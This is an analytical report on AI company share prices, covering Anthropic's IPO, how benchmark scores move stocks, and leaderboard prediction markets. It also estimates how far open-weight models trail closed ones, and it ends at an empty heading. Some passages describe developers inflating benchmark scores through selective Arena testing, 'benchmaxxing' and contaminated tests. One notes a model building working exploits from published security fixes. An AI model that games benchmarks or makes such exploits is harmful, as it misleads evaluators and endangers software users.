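OpenAI put off its own listing until 2027 and tried to raise $30 billion privately in the autumn. It sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, up from $852 billion earlier in the year, according to Baystreet.ca's *Anthropic Files IPO Prospectus With Wall Street Regulator*. By early November investors had committed only $11 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Is Anthropic About To Delay The Biggest IPO Ever?* (2026).

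OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, so its investors were paying 25 times revenue, compared with 19 times at Anthropic's offer price. At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would have been worth about $930 billion. The comparison is rough because the two companies count revenue differently. OpenAI had found buyers for just over a third of the shares it wanted to sell.

SpaceX raised $75 billion in June at $135 a share, valuing the company at $1.77 trillion. Its shares rose 19% on the first day, slightly more than Anthropic's 17%. Since SpaceX earns much of its money from rockets and satellites, a first-day jump of this size probably reflects the appeal of a scarce, famous stock more than views about AI. SpaceX's value fell from $2.1 trillion on its first day to about $1.95 trillion by mid-November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

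Some buyers of Anthropic's shares also had reasons to invest that ordinary shareholders lacked. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares at the offer price in the private sale. They supply AI developers with chips or computing, so they can profit from Anthropic's spending even if the shares do badly.

Anthropic's listing made it possible to separate investors' views of one developer from their views of AI as a whole. On 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's revenue was below target, Anthropic's shares fell to $111.52, about 8% below the previous close and roughly the same drop as the chip makers'. They then closed 4.1% up, at a record $126, while the chip makers' shares stayed down. The German article *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) describes this as the first time the market had clearly distinguished between AI developers. Investors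 seem to have first taken the news as a sign of weak demand for AI, and later as a sign that customers were choosing Claude over ChatGPT.

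## Do benchmark results move investors' expectations?

Benchmark results can move a share price when they surprise investors and the company depends heavily on its models. Shares in Zhipu, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, have both risen and fallen by about 30% in a day on news of a new model. Shares in Alphabet, Google's owner, usually move by a few per cent on such news, and other events often explain part of the change. The effect of a score is hard to isolate because developers publish scores together with a new product and its price.

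### How a score reaches a share price

A developer usually publishes a model's benchmark scores on the day of release, next to those of its rivals. Leaderboards such as Arena then rank the model, and journalists summarise the rankings. Investors use these summaries to guess which developers will win customers, how much they can charge and how many chips they will buy.

Reports of benchmark results can omit details. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, wrote that an Arena ranking put Moonshot's Kimi K3 ahead of every other available model. But according to Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, K3 had topped Arena's leaderboard for front-end code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see.

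A benchmark result should move a company's share price only as far as it surprises investors. Suppose they think that topping the leaderboards would add $100 billion to the company's market value, and that its next model has a 70% chance of doing so. The share price already includes $70 billion of that gain. The company's market value then rises by another $30 billion if the model comes top, and falls by $70 billion if it doesn't.

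Early access and leaks spread news of a model's performance over the weeks before its release. If investors think leadership is worth $100 billion to a company, and testers' reports raise its chance of leading from 70% to 90%, the company's value rises by $20 billion before the release. Only $10 billion is left to gain on release day if the model does take the lead. A study of that day alone would find a tenth of what investors think leadership is worth.

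Share prices can also react when a model is delayed. Alphabet's shares fell 4% on 16 July 2026 after reports that Google was delaying a flagship model (Towfighi and Isidore, *Nasdaq, S&P 500 drop 1% after China’s latest AI breakthrough*).

### Studies of releases and record scores

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski used the previous 13 weeks of data to estimate how sensitive each company's shares were to growth in AI use. They measured AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. From the day of a leading developer's release to five trading days later, the most sensitive fifth of shares gained 1.7 percentage points more than the least sensitive fifth. After they adjusted for well-known patterns in share returns, the gap was 0.9 points and only marginally significant.

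From five days before a release to ten days after, the gap reached about 3.5 points, and it began to open before release day. Leaks could explain this pattern, but so could developers tending to release models when AI shares were already rising. The sensitive shares also outperformed by 0.34 points a week in weeks when no leading developer released a model, compared with 0.60 points across all weeks.

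The study provides little evidence about the effect of benchmark scores, because it treats disappointing and successful releases the same way. Its measure also differs from enthusiasm for chip makers. Among S&P 500 companies, the advertising software firm AppLovin had the most positive sensitivity to AI use, while AMD was among the most negative.

Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) examined 392 occasions between February 2023 and March 2026 when a model set a new record on one of 46 benchmarks. For each record, it estimated how the company's shares would normally have moved with the S&P 500, then added up the differences between the actual and normal returns from two days before the record to ten days after.

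| Developer | Records | Average return beyond normal | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 64 | +2.4% | 0.0009 |
| OpenAI (using Microsoft's shares) | 169 | −1.3% | 0.0003 |
| Meta | 6 | +11.3% | 0.03 |
| Microsoft | 4 | −2.0% | 0.0000 |

Synopticon Research marked all four of its results as statistically significant but summarised them as "Markets don't care". The summary is probably closer to the truth than the p-values, which assume that each record is separate evidence, even though one launch can set records on many benchmarks in a day. For Microsoft's four records, the average return equals the median and the test statistic is infinite. That happens only when all four returns are identical, so the records almost certainly came from a single day.

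The same problem could undo the result for Google. If its 64 records came from eight launches with eight records each, the test statistic of 3.47 would shrink to

3.47 ÷ √8 ≈ 1.2,

well short of the 2 or so that researchers usually require. Microsoft is also a poor stand-in for OpenAI, since most of its profit comes from other businesses.

Both studies are compatible with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that neither Nvidia nor the S&P 500 reacted systematically. Investors may also have grown used to steady progress. In a Harvard class project, Zheng, Chung and colleagues found that Treasury yields moved less around announcements in 2024 and 2025 than around earlier ones, although the earlier ones coincided with a banking crisis.

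### Bard and Gemini 3

Alphabet lost $100 billion of market value in February 2023 after an advertisement showed its chatbot, Bard, which was not yet open to the public, wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system (Olson, 2023, *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). The shares fell as much as 9% on 8 February, while Microsoft's rose 3%. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, report that trading volume was nearly three times its recent average, and also attribute the fall to a company event that failed to impress.

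No benchmark was involved, and one wrong answer is very little evidence of how good a model is. But investors were already worried that ChatGPT would take customers from Google's search engine, and the mistake suggested that Google had rushed its response to ChatGPT.

Alphabet's shares rose when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. The model took first place on Arena and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. The day after the release, the shares climbed as much as 6.9%, their biggest rise in two months, according to Finance News Network's *Alphabet Shares Surge on AI Model Hype*. Later that day they were up only a little over 3%, according to Wallstreetcn's *The Google Gemini 3 model has gained market recognition* (2025). A 3% gain added roughly $100 billion to Alphabet's market value, about what it had lost over Bard.

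*Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now 'fully awake'* (Bergen and Purnell, 2025) reports that Alphabet added nearly $1 trillion of value between mid-October and late November. The rise began a month before the release of Gemini 3, which many people credit for it. Warren Buffett's company had also bought a $4.9 billion stake in Alphabet, Google's cloud business was growing, and a report on 24 November said that Meta might buy Google's chips. Nvidia fell as much as 5.5% the next day, and the chip report is a more likely cause than the leaderboard change a week earlier.

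In January 2026, after the benchmark scores came out, Alphabet announced that Apple would base its next generation of AI models on Gemini. Alphabet's shares rose as much as 1.7% that day and then gave up the gain, according to Marianas Variety's *Alphabet hits $4 trillion valuation as AI refocus lifts sentiment*. The small reaction makes sense if investors had already allowed for such deals when they raised the share price in the autumn.

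### Kimi K3, Zhipu and MiniMax

Kimi K3 came sooner than people who follow AI closely had expected. Dario Amodei had not expected a Chinese model so near the frontier for another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. Its developer, Moonshot, had no public shares, so its rivals' share prices give the best evidence of the effect on investors. On 17 July the Nasdaq fell 1.4% and the chip maker TSMC fell 7%, but Zhipu, a Chinese developer of open-weight models also known as Z.ai, fell almost 30%. Oil prices and profit-taking can explain a weak day for the Nasdaq, but not why Zhipu fell 20 times as far.

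Zhipu's shares fell another 19.6% the following Monday, for a total loss of about 44% in two trading days. Goldman Sachs attributed Friday's falls to doubts about prices and about how long any Chinese developer can keep the lead, according to The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*.

Zhipu was unusually exposed to such doubts. Its market value passed HK$880 billion ($112 billion) in late May, according to Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026), although its 2025 revenue was only 724 million yuan (about $100 million). That valued Zhipu at more than 1,000 times its 2025 revenue, compared with about 19 times annualised revenue for Anthropic at its offer price. Even if Zhipu's sales had tripled since, the multiple would have been above 300. Nearly all of Zhipu's value depended on it remaining a leader for years.

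The table lists some of the largest moves in 2026 for Zhipu and its Hong Kong-listed rival MiniMax.

| Date | Zhipu | MiniMax | News reported at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 February | +30% | +11% | New models from both; a call by China's premier for wider use of AI |
| 16 February | +4.7% | +25% | Comparisons of MiniMax's M2.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 8 July | +16% | +17% | Large investors kept their Zhipu shares when a ban on selling ended |
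| 17 July | Almost −30% | Fell sharply | Release of Kimi K3 |
| 20 July | −19.6% | −11.8% | Continued reaction to Kimi K3 |
| 27 November | +19.6% | +18.4% | None |
| 4 December | Over +20% | Over +40% | None |

The figures for 8 July, 27 November and 4 December are from during the trading day.

On 12 February investors were reacting to Zhipu's own claims that its new model, GLM-5, came close to Claude Opus 4.5 on coding benchmarks and beat Gemini 3 Pro on some tests. CNBC could not verify these claims (*Zhipu leads rally in Chinese AI stocks*). The premier's speech probably mattered less, since Tencent and Alibaba, which also develop AI, both fell more than 2%. Four days later an analyst attributed the jump in MiniMax's shares partly to its model performing close to Opus 4.6 on a software engineering benchmark, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% as optimism over Chinese AI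 firms grows*.

Both shares also move this much without benchmark news. 钛媒体's *大模型港股涨幅扩大，MINIMAX、智谱涨超16%* links the July gain to investors who had promised to keep their shares. Neither 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026) nor 东方财富网's *港股大模型“双雄”持续拉升* (2026) gives a reason for the rises of late November and early December. A 30% rise on the day of a release is therefore much weaker evidence for Zhipu than it would be for Alphabet. The falls after Kimi K3 are stronger evidence, because two big drops in a row followed one identifiable surprise.

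### Prediction markets on the best model

Some prediction markets let people bet on which company's model will top a particular public leaderboard at a set time. A contract pays $1 if the named company's model is on top, so a price of 60 cents implies about a 60% chance.

Contracts on the exchange Kalshi cover the LiveBench coding average on the morning of 31 December 2026. LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions to keep models from memorising answers. In late August Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94, and Anthropic's contract cost nearly 60 cents. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that an eight-member panel gave Anthropic only a 35% chance and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight thought a new coding model from OpenAI was most likely to change the result.

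Someone who trusted the panel could bet against Anthropic for about 40 cents and expect to get back an average of 65 cents. Either traders disagreed with the panel or too few people cared to make the bet. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies with no contract on Kalshi. If one of them wins, all nine contracts pay nothing, so by the panel's estimates the nine together were worth 90.5 cents.

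Settlement rules can affect a contract's outcome as much as the models do. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes a December 2025 contract that used Arena scores with "style control" on, which corrects for votes a model wins through formatting and length. A similar contract for October 2025 used scores without the correction. If two companies tied, the one that came first in the alphabet won. Struct records 1,636 traders and a volume of $240,000 for the October question on xAI, a tiny sum compared with trading in Alphabet's shares.

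There is little evidence about how accurate these contracts have been. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, argues that large prediction markets probably give the best probability that existing knowledge allows, and that insider trading only makes them more accurate. Employees who have seen an unreleased model's scores would be ideal insiders. But the column's example is a question about Iran's leadership with $6 million invested in it, so the argument may not apply to these contracts.

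Monthly leaderboard contracts give only 12 results a year, which is too few to judge well whether traders' prices are accurate. If traders price the favourite at 60% every month and are right, it should win about seven times a year. If its true chance is only 45%, it will still win seven or more times in about a quarter of years. The results are even less informative because one company often leads for several months in a row. Prices in the last few days before settlement will look accurate whatever the traders' skill, because anyone can check the leaderboard.

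### How much a score should count

Investors see the scores that developers choose to publish. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 substantially outperformed Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, ranked it third. In late August, K3 was ninth on LiveBench's coding average. Because rankings vary by test, a company can pick the most flattering one. Moonshot also admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a weakness that benchmark scores can miss.

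*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) objects that nobody has to check a developer's scores before release. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. The competition has 30 questions, so the gap is about a fifth of one question. Investors had good reason to ignore which model was ahead, and the low cost of reaching the same score mattered more. The paper also points out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark on which its own models are tested.

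When Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised second place on the Arena leaderboard. An experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download, had earned that rank. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the release. Arena let developers do this and publish only the best result. Its operators disputed several of the paper's findings.

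Picking the best of many results inflates a score even if the variants are equally good. If each variant's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so a 20-point lead means winning 53% of votes. More votes after publication would gradually remove the error, but investors react to the first ranking.

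Some critics also accused Moonshot of "benchmaxxing" Kimi K3, or training it to do well on standard tests at the expense of general use. Malik Ahmed Khan of the research firm Morningstar doubted that K3 could match Claude Fable 5 on real work, because open models have a history of inflated scores.

In February 2026, the month of MiniMax's 25% jump, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had stopped being a useful measure of coding skill. Some of its problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If a tenth of the problems reject every correct solution, a model can score above 90% only by memorising some of the expected answers. Gaps of one or two points between models become meaningless well before scores reach that limit. Stanford HAI, a university institute, graded 24 benchmarks and found that their quality varied widely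 and that most were better designed than implemented.

Customers care about price, reliability and manner as well as benchmark scores. In the week K3 came out, the five most-used models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies, and none of them held the top score. In IBM's *AI's new benchmark rule*, Arena co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos says that GPT-4.5 did badly on many benchmarks but people loved it. Heavy use is also a poor guide to revenue. Anthropic charged $50 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of Claude Fable 5's output, while DeepSeek charged $0.87 for the same amount from its V4 model, so DeepSeek had to sell about 57 tokens to earn what Anthropic earned from one.

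*Making GenAI valuable* (2026), an article in Big Data & Society, argues that benchmarks help to create the value they are supposed to measure. Zhipu shows how this could happen. At its May valuation, selling new shares equal to 1% of the company would have raised about $1.1 billion, roughly ten times its 2025 revenue. If benchmark scores raised the share price, Zhipu could sell shares to pay for the chips and staff needed to build a better model, which would then seem to justify the price.

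Even if this argument is true, benchmarks could still predict which models people will find useful. According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), most public benchmarks distract businesses, but software engineering tests help companies choose models for coding. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, made such a choice when it built its Composer 2 agent on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an earlier model that developers liked for its strong coding and low price.

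Synopticon Research also compared each developer's share of OpenRouter use in the eight weeks before a record score with its share in the four weeks after. Anthropic's share rose by 49% on average and OpenAI's by 17%, but OpenAI's median change was a fall of 2.4%, so its average gain came from a few successful launches. Google's 4% increase could have been due to chance. Anthropic's rise is large enough to suggest that record scores and demand go together, though customers may just have been trying a new model. OpenRouter carries only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are disproportionately software developers, the people most likely to read benchmark tables.

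## Is the gap between leading and following developers widening?

By most measures, the gap is not clearly widening. On public benchmarks, the best open-weight models have usually been three to six months behind the best closed ones, and the top American developers overtake one another every few weeks. On private tests, whose questions developers cannot practise on, the lag is nearly twice as long and has grown since early 2025. Leading developers also spend far more on computing than their followers, which could widen the gap.

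### Points and months

The gap may mean the distance between the top few developers, between closed and open-weight models, or between the United States and China. The last two are now almost the same, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, as Epoch AI notes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build open models, recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that these two gaps differed more when the leading open-weight models were almost always Meta's Llamas.

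Researchers measure each gap either in points, as the leader's score minus the follower's on the same day, or in months, as the capability lag. If the frontier rises at a steady speed, the two are linked:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year.

Progress on the Epoch index sped up in September 2024, from about 6 points a year to 14. A follower that stayed exactly six months behind would have gone from 3 points behind to 7, so the gap would have more than doubled in points without changing in months. Zvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3* in July 2026, judging that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

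### A worked example

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass that score, reaching 153.45 on 18 November 2025, about five months (153 days) earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had come close in October 2025 with 150.21.

The best closed model on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.73, so Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind. At 14 points a year, that is

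12 × 6.1 ÷ 14 ≈ 5.2 months.

The two methods agree because the frontier had been rising at close to its usual speed. But a small change in a model's score can change its lag by months, because the frontier moves in jumps. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and its lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K2.6's score is much wider than 1.6 points, running from 148.4 to 159.3.

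Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty by recalculating the index many times, each time with a random resample of the benchmark scores. It treats an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open one comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, a rule that favors the follower. This gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, but the lag is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the six-month figure fits the scores better.

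The result also depends on the day of measurement, because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and measured each model's lag on the day its weights came out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on that day, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026.

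Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, according to Axios, 100 days before 4 November. If no other open-weight model overtook Kimi K3 in that time, its lag grew from 95 days to 195, averaging 145. Open-weight models would then have been nearly five months behind on average, compared with two and three months when measured on release days.

### Estimates since October 2025

Researchers have estimated the lag in several ways. Epoch AI bases its general figures on the Capabilities Index, and its *Open-weight models* lists narrower estimates for cybersecurity and for a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both government bodies, run their own evaluations. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit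 behind the Firefox browser, used METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match particular closed ones. The figures from Lambert and Zvi are personal judgements.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
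| End of 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| February 2026 | Lambert | Open-weight and closed models | About 6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity, with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
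| July 2026 | Zvi | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier | 4 months or more, probably 6 |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Time taken to match the first strong agents | 4.8 and 6 months |
| September 2026 | Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
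| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 3 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 6 months |

The estimates differ more because of the choice of test than because of their dates. General indices built mostly from public benchmarks put the gap at three to six months, while more specialised tests often put it at six to eight. Only two of the organisations give an earlier estimate of the same gap. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, while AISI's range for cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months to 4–7.

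Neither change is strong evidence of a trend. Epoch AI compared a 34-month average with one covering only five months. The gap in points barely moved, from about 7 to 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 for the later figure. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on short cybersecurity tasks and one from November 2025 on long ones. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity skill that AISI had recorded. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-month lag means the best open-weight model was still no better at cybersecurity than the closed frontier in mid-April, before GPT-5.5's release on 23 April.

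Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months for Chinese models and three months for open-weight models, although most of the models are the same. The Chinese figure is higher partly because the test is stricter, since a Chinese model has to come within one point of an American one to count as level with it. The Chinese average also includes a long early period when no Chinese model could match GPT-4, which lasted until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

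Cloutier and colleagues argue that followers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three periods and, using benchmarks current in each, find that the time needed to match a period's first leading model has halved with each new period. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current period, which began with models that can carry out long tasks using software tools, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5.

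Three periods are very few to infer a trend from, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, well over half the earlier lag of 8.5 months. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, a new closed model came out every 120 days on average in the reasoning period and every 51 days in the current one. The lag of 8.5 months in the reasoning period therefore spanned about two releases, while the current lag of 4.8 months spans about three. Followers now catch up with a given model sooner, but leaders have released more models by then. Each of those releases may be a smaller step than before, so this doesn't prove that followers are falling behind either.

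Mozilla's figures imply that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months and then overtake them. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. Open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, which is 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 doublings, and they gain 1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 0.075 doublings a month. Eleven months is a long extrapolation, and followers who learn partly by copying will find it harder to pass the leaders than to approach them. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

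### Why the real lag is probably longer

**Models that developers hold back.** Every estimate in the table starts from a closed model's release, but developers finish training models well before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Claude Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo matched Claude Fable 5's score 175 days after that release. If Claude Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos, Ergo was 289 days behind. Followers also take time to release finished models, which offsets some of this difference. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, so the delay isn't new. Counting it makes the lag longer but doesn't show that the lag is growing.

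Training a model to do well on a benchmark is harder when the questions are private. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. The lag is the number of months between the first closed model to pass a score threshold and the first open-weight model to pass it. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since, which is the best evidence that the gap is widening.

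The lag measured on private tests may be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, and faulty setups there can lower scores. Some of these tests are also only partly private, and the known leaks favoured closed models. But these problems would have to be large to explain a difference of about four months, and they don't obviously explain why the lag on public tests grew as well.

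A follower can train its model on the answers of a better one, a method usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives an example of how distillation can make a model look stronger on some tests than it is overall. When DeepSeek trained a very small model on R1's answers, the small model scored 83.9% on the MATH benchmark, compared with R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with R1's 71.5%. An index that relied heavily on tests like MATH would have greatly understated the gap between the two models.

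Distillation may also affect how long a lag lasts, because it works only while followers have a stronger model to learn from. Leading developers could slow their followers by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

The gap between open-weight and closed models can change when a company changes its policy on publishing weights, even if no model gets better or worse. Meta used to publish its leading models' weights but kept Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, closed. Muse Spark scored 155.1. If Meta had published its weights, the gap on 20 April would have been 2.6 points instead of 6.1.

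### The leaders are close together

Epoch AI's table also shows how far apart the main developers were on 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. The last column gives the time since any developer first reached each score.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
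| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro starts at 155.8, below the scores of Google's and Anthropic's best models, so even the order of the top three is uncertain. The lead also changed often. Google took it from OpenAI in November 2025, OpenAI regained it in December, Google led again on 19 February, OpenAI led again on 5 March, and Anthropic led by June.

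In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate. Eight days after Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI still missed its sales target that month, so matching a rival's score was not enough to win the rival's customers.

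### Why the gap might widen

Computing power is the followers' biggest disadvantage. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have much less money to spend on catching up.

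China also has a shortage of good chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the specifications of Chinese chips are improving but their software is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

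Given these differences, Lambert had expected the closed models' lead to grow. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that he was surprised it had not. One explanation he has suggested is that capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, so each doubling adds about the same amount.

A rough calculation shows what that would mean. If a leader's computing grows fourfold a year, a follower with a tenth as much is

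log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

behind, or 20 months. A lag of six months corresponds to half the leader's computing, since 4^0.5 = 2. Followers that really have a tenth as much must therefore get about five times as much out of it. The calculation treats spending as a measure of training, although much of the money pays for running models for customers.

A fivefold gain in efficiency is plausible. Epoch AI thinks distillation could make training several times more efficient, though probably not ten times. Followers also copy published methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But even a developer that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with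 it. Leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their weights.

The same arithmetic shows how quickly the gap might widen. If the leaders' computing grew fourfold a year and the followers' threefold, the followers would lose

12 × log(4 ÷ 3) ÷ log 4 ≈ 2.5 months

a year. The estimates of the current lag differ by more than that, so it could take two years or more for such a widening to become obvious.

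The gap could widen even if the ratio of computing power between leaders and followers stayed the same. Leading developers can use their best models to speed up their own research before anyone else has access to them. Lambert adds that leading developers learn from the people who use tools such as Claude Code every day, and that followers have fewer such users. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

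Lambert also expected Chinese open-weight developers to start running short of money as early as late 2026, and their models to show the effect three to nine months later. But after Kimi K3's success, Moonshot told investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months, which would give it another source of money. Zvi thinks Kimi K3 was partly a one-off gain. It was the largest open-weight model yet, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot will find it hard to repeat such an increase soon. He also notes that its preliminary score on the Epoch index was exactly on the Chinese trend line. Investors who sold chip shares after its release were therefore reacting to a model that had kept the usual pace.

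### What a lag of a few months is worth

Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 60% as much. It was two points behind Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. On a test of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 came within about four points of Claude Opus 4.8 at less than a fifth of the cost per test.

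Customers use the cheaper models heavily. Eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers did at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Yet closed models received 96% of spending through OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

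These facts are compatible, though their dates differ. If open-weight models handled 30% of the text at a tenth of the price, they would earn 3 cents for every 70 cents that closed models earned, or about 4% of the total. Customers who pay ten times as much for a model that is a few months ahead must think the lead is worth the price for at least some tasks. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says companies make this choice task by task. Lambert expects open-weight models to take over repetitive automated work, while closed models keep the customers who bring new problems every day.

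For tasks of the first kind, the lag matters less than whether a model is good enough. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI found that it could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Once an open-weight model can do a job reliably, further progress at the frontier gives customers little reason to pay more for that job.

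But most customers can't run the best open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips to run it. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. Customers who must keep their data on their own machines but can't afford that much hardware therefore face a much longer lag than three or four months.

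## Why might prices and AI progress diverge?

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved famous problems in mathematics while AI shares fell. Some investors conclude that the rest of the market has not noticed how fast AI is advancing. Others think prices have sensibly followed expected profits, which depend on much besides capability. A third group thinks AI shares are still too expensive because borrowed money is keeping their prices high. Even an investor who knew which group was right would struggle to bet enough to correct prices.

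### The case that markets underprice AI

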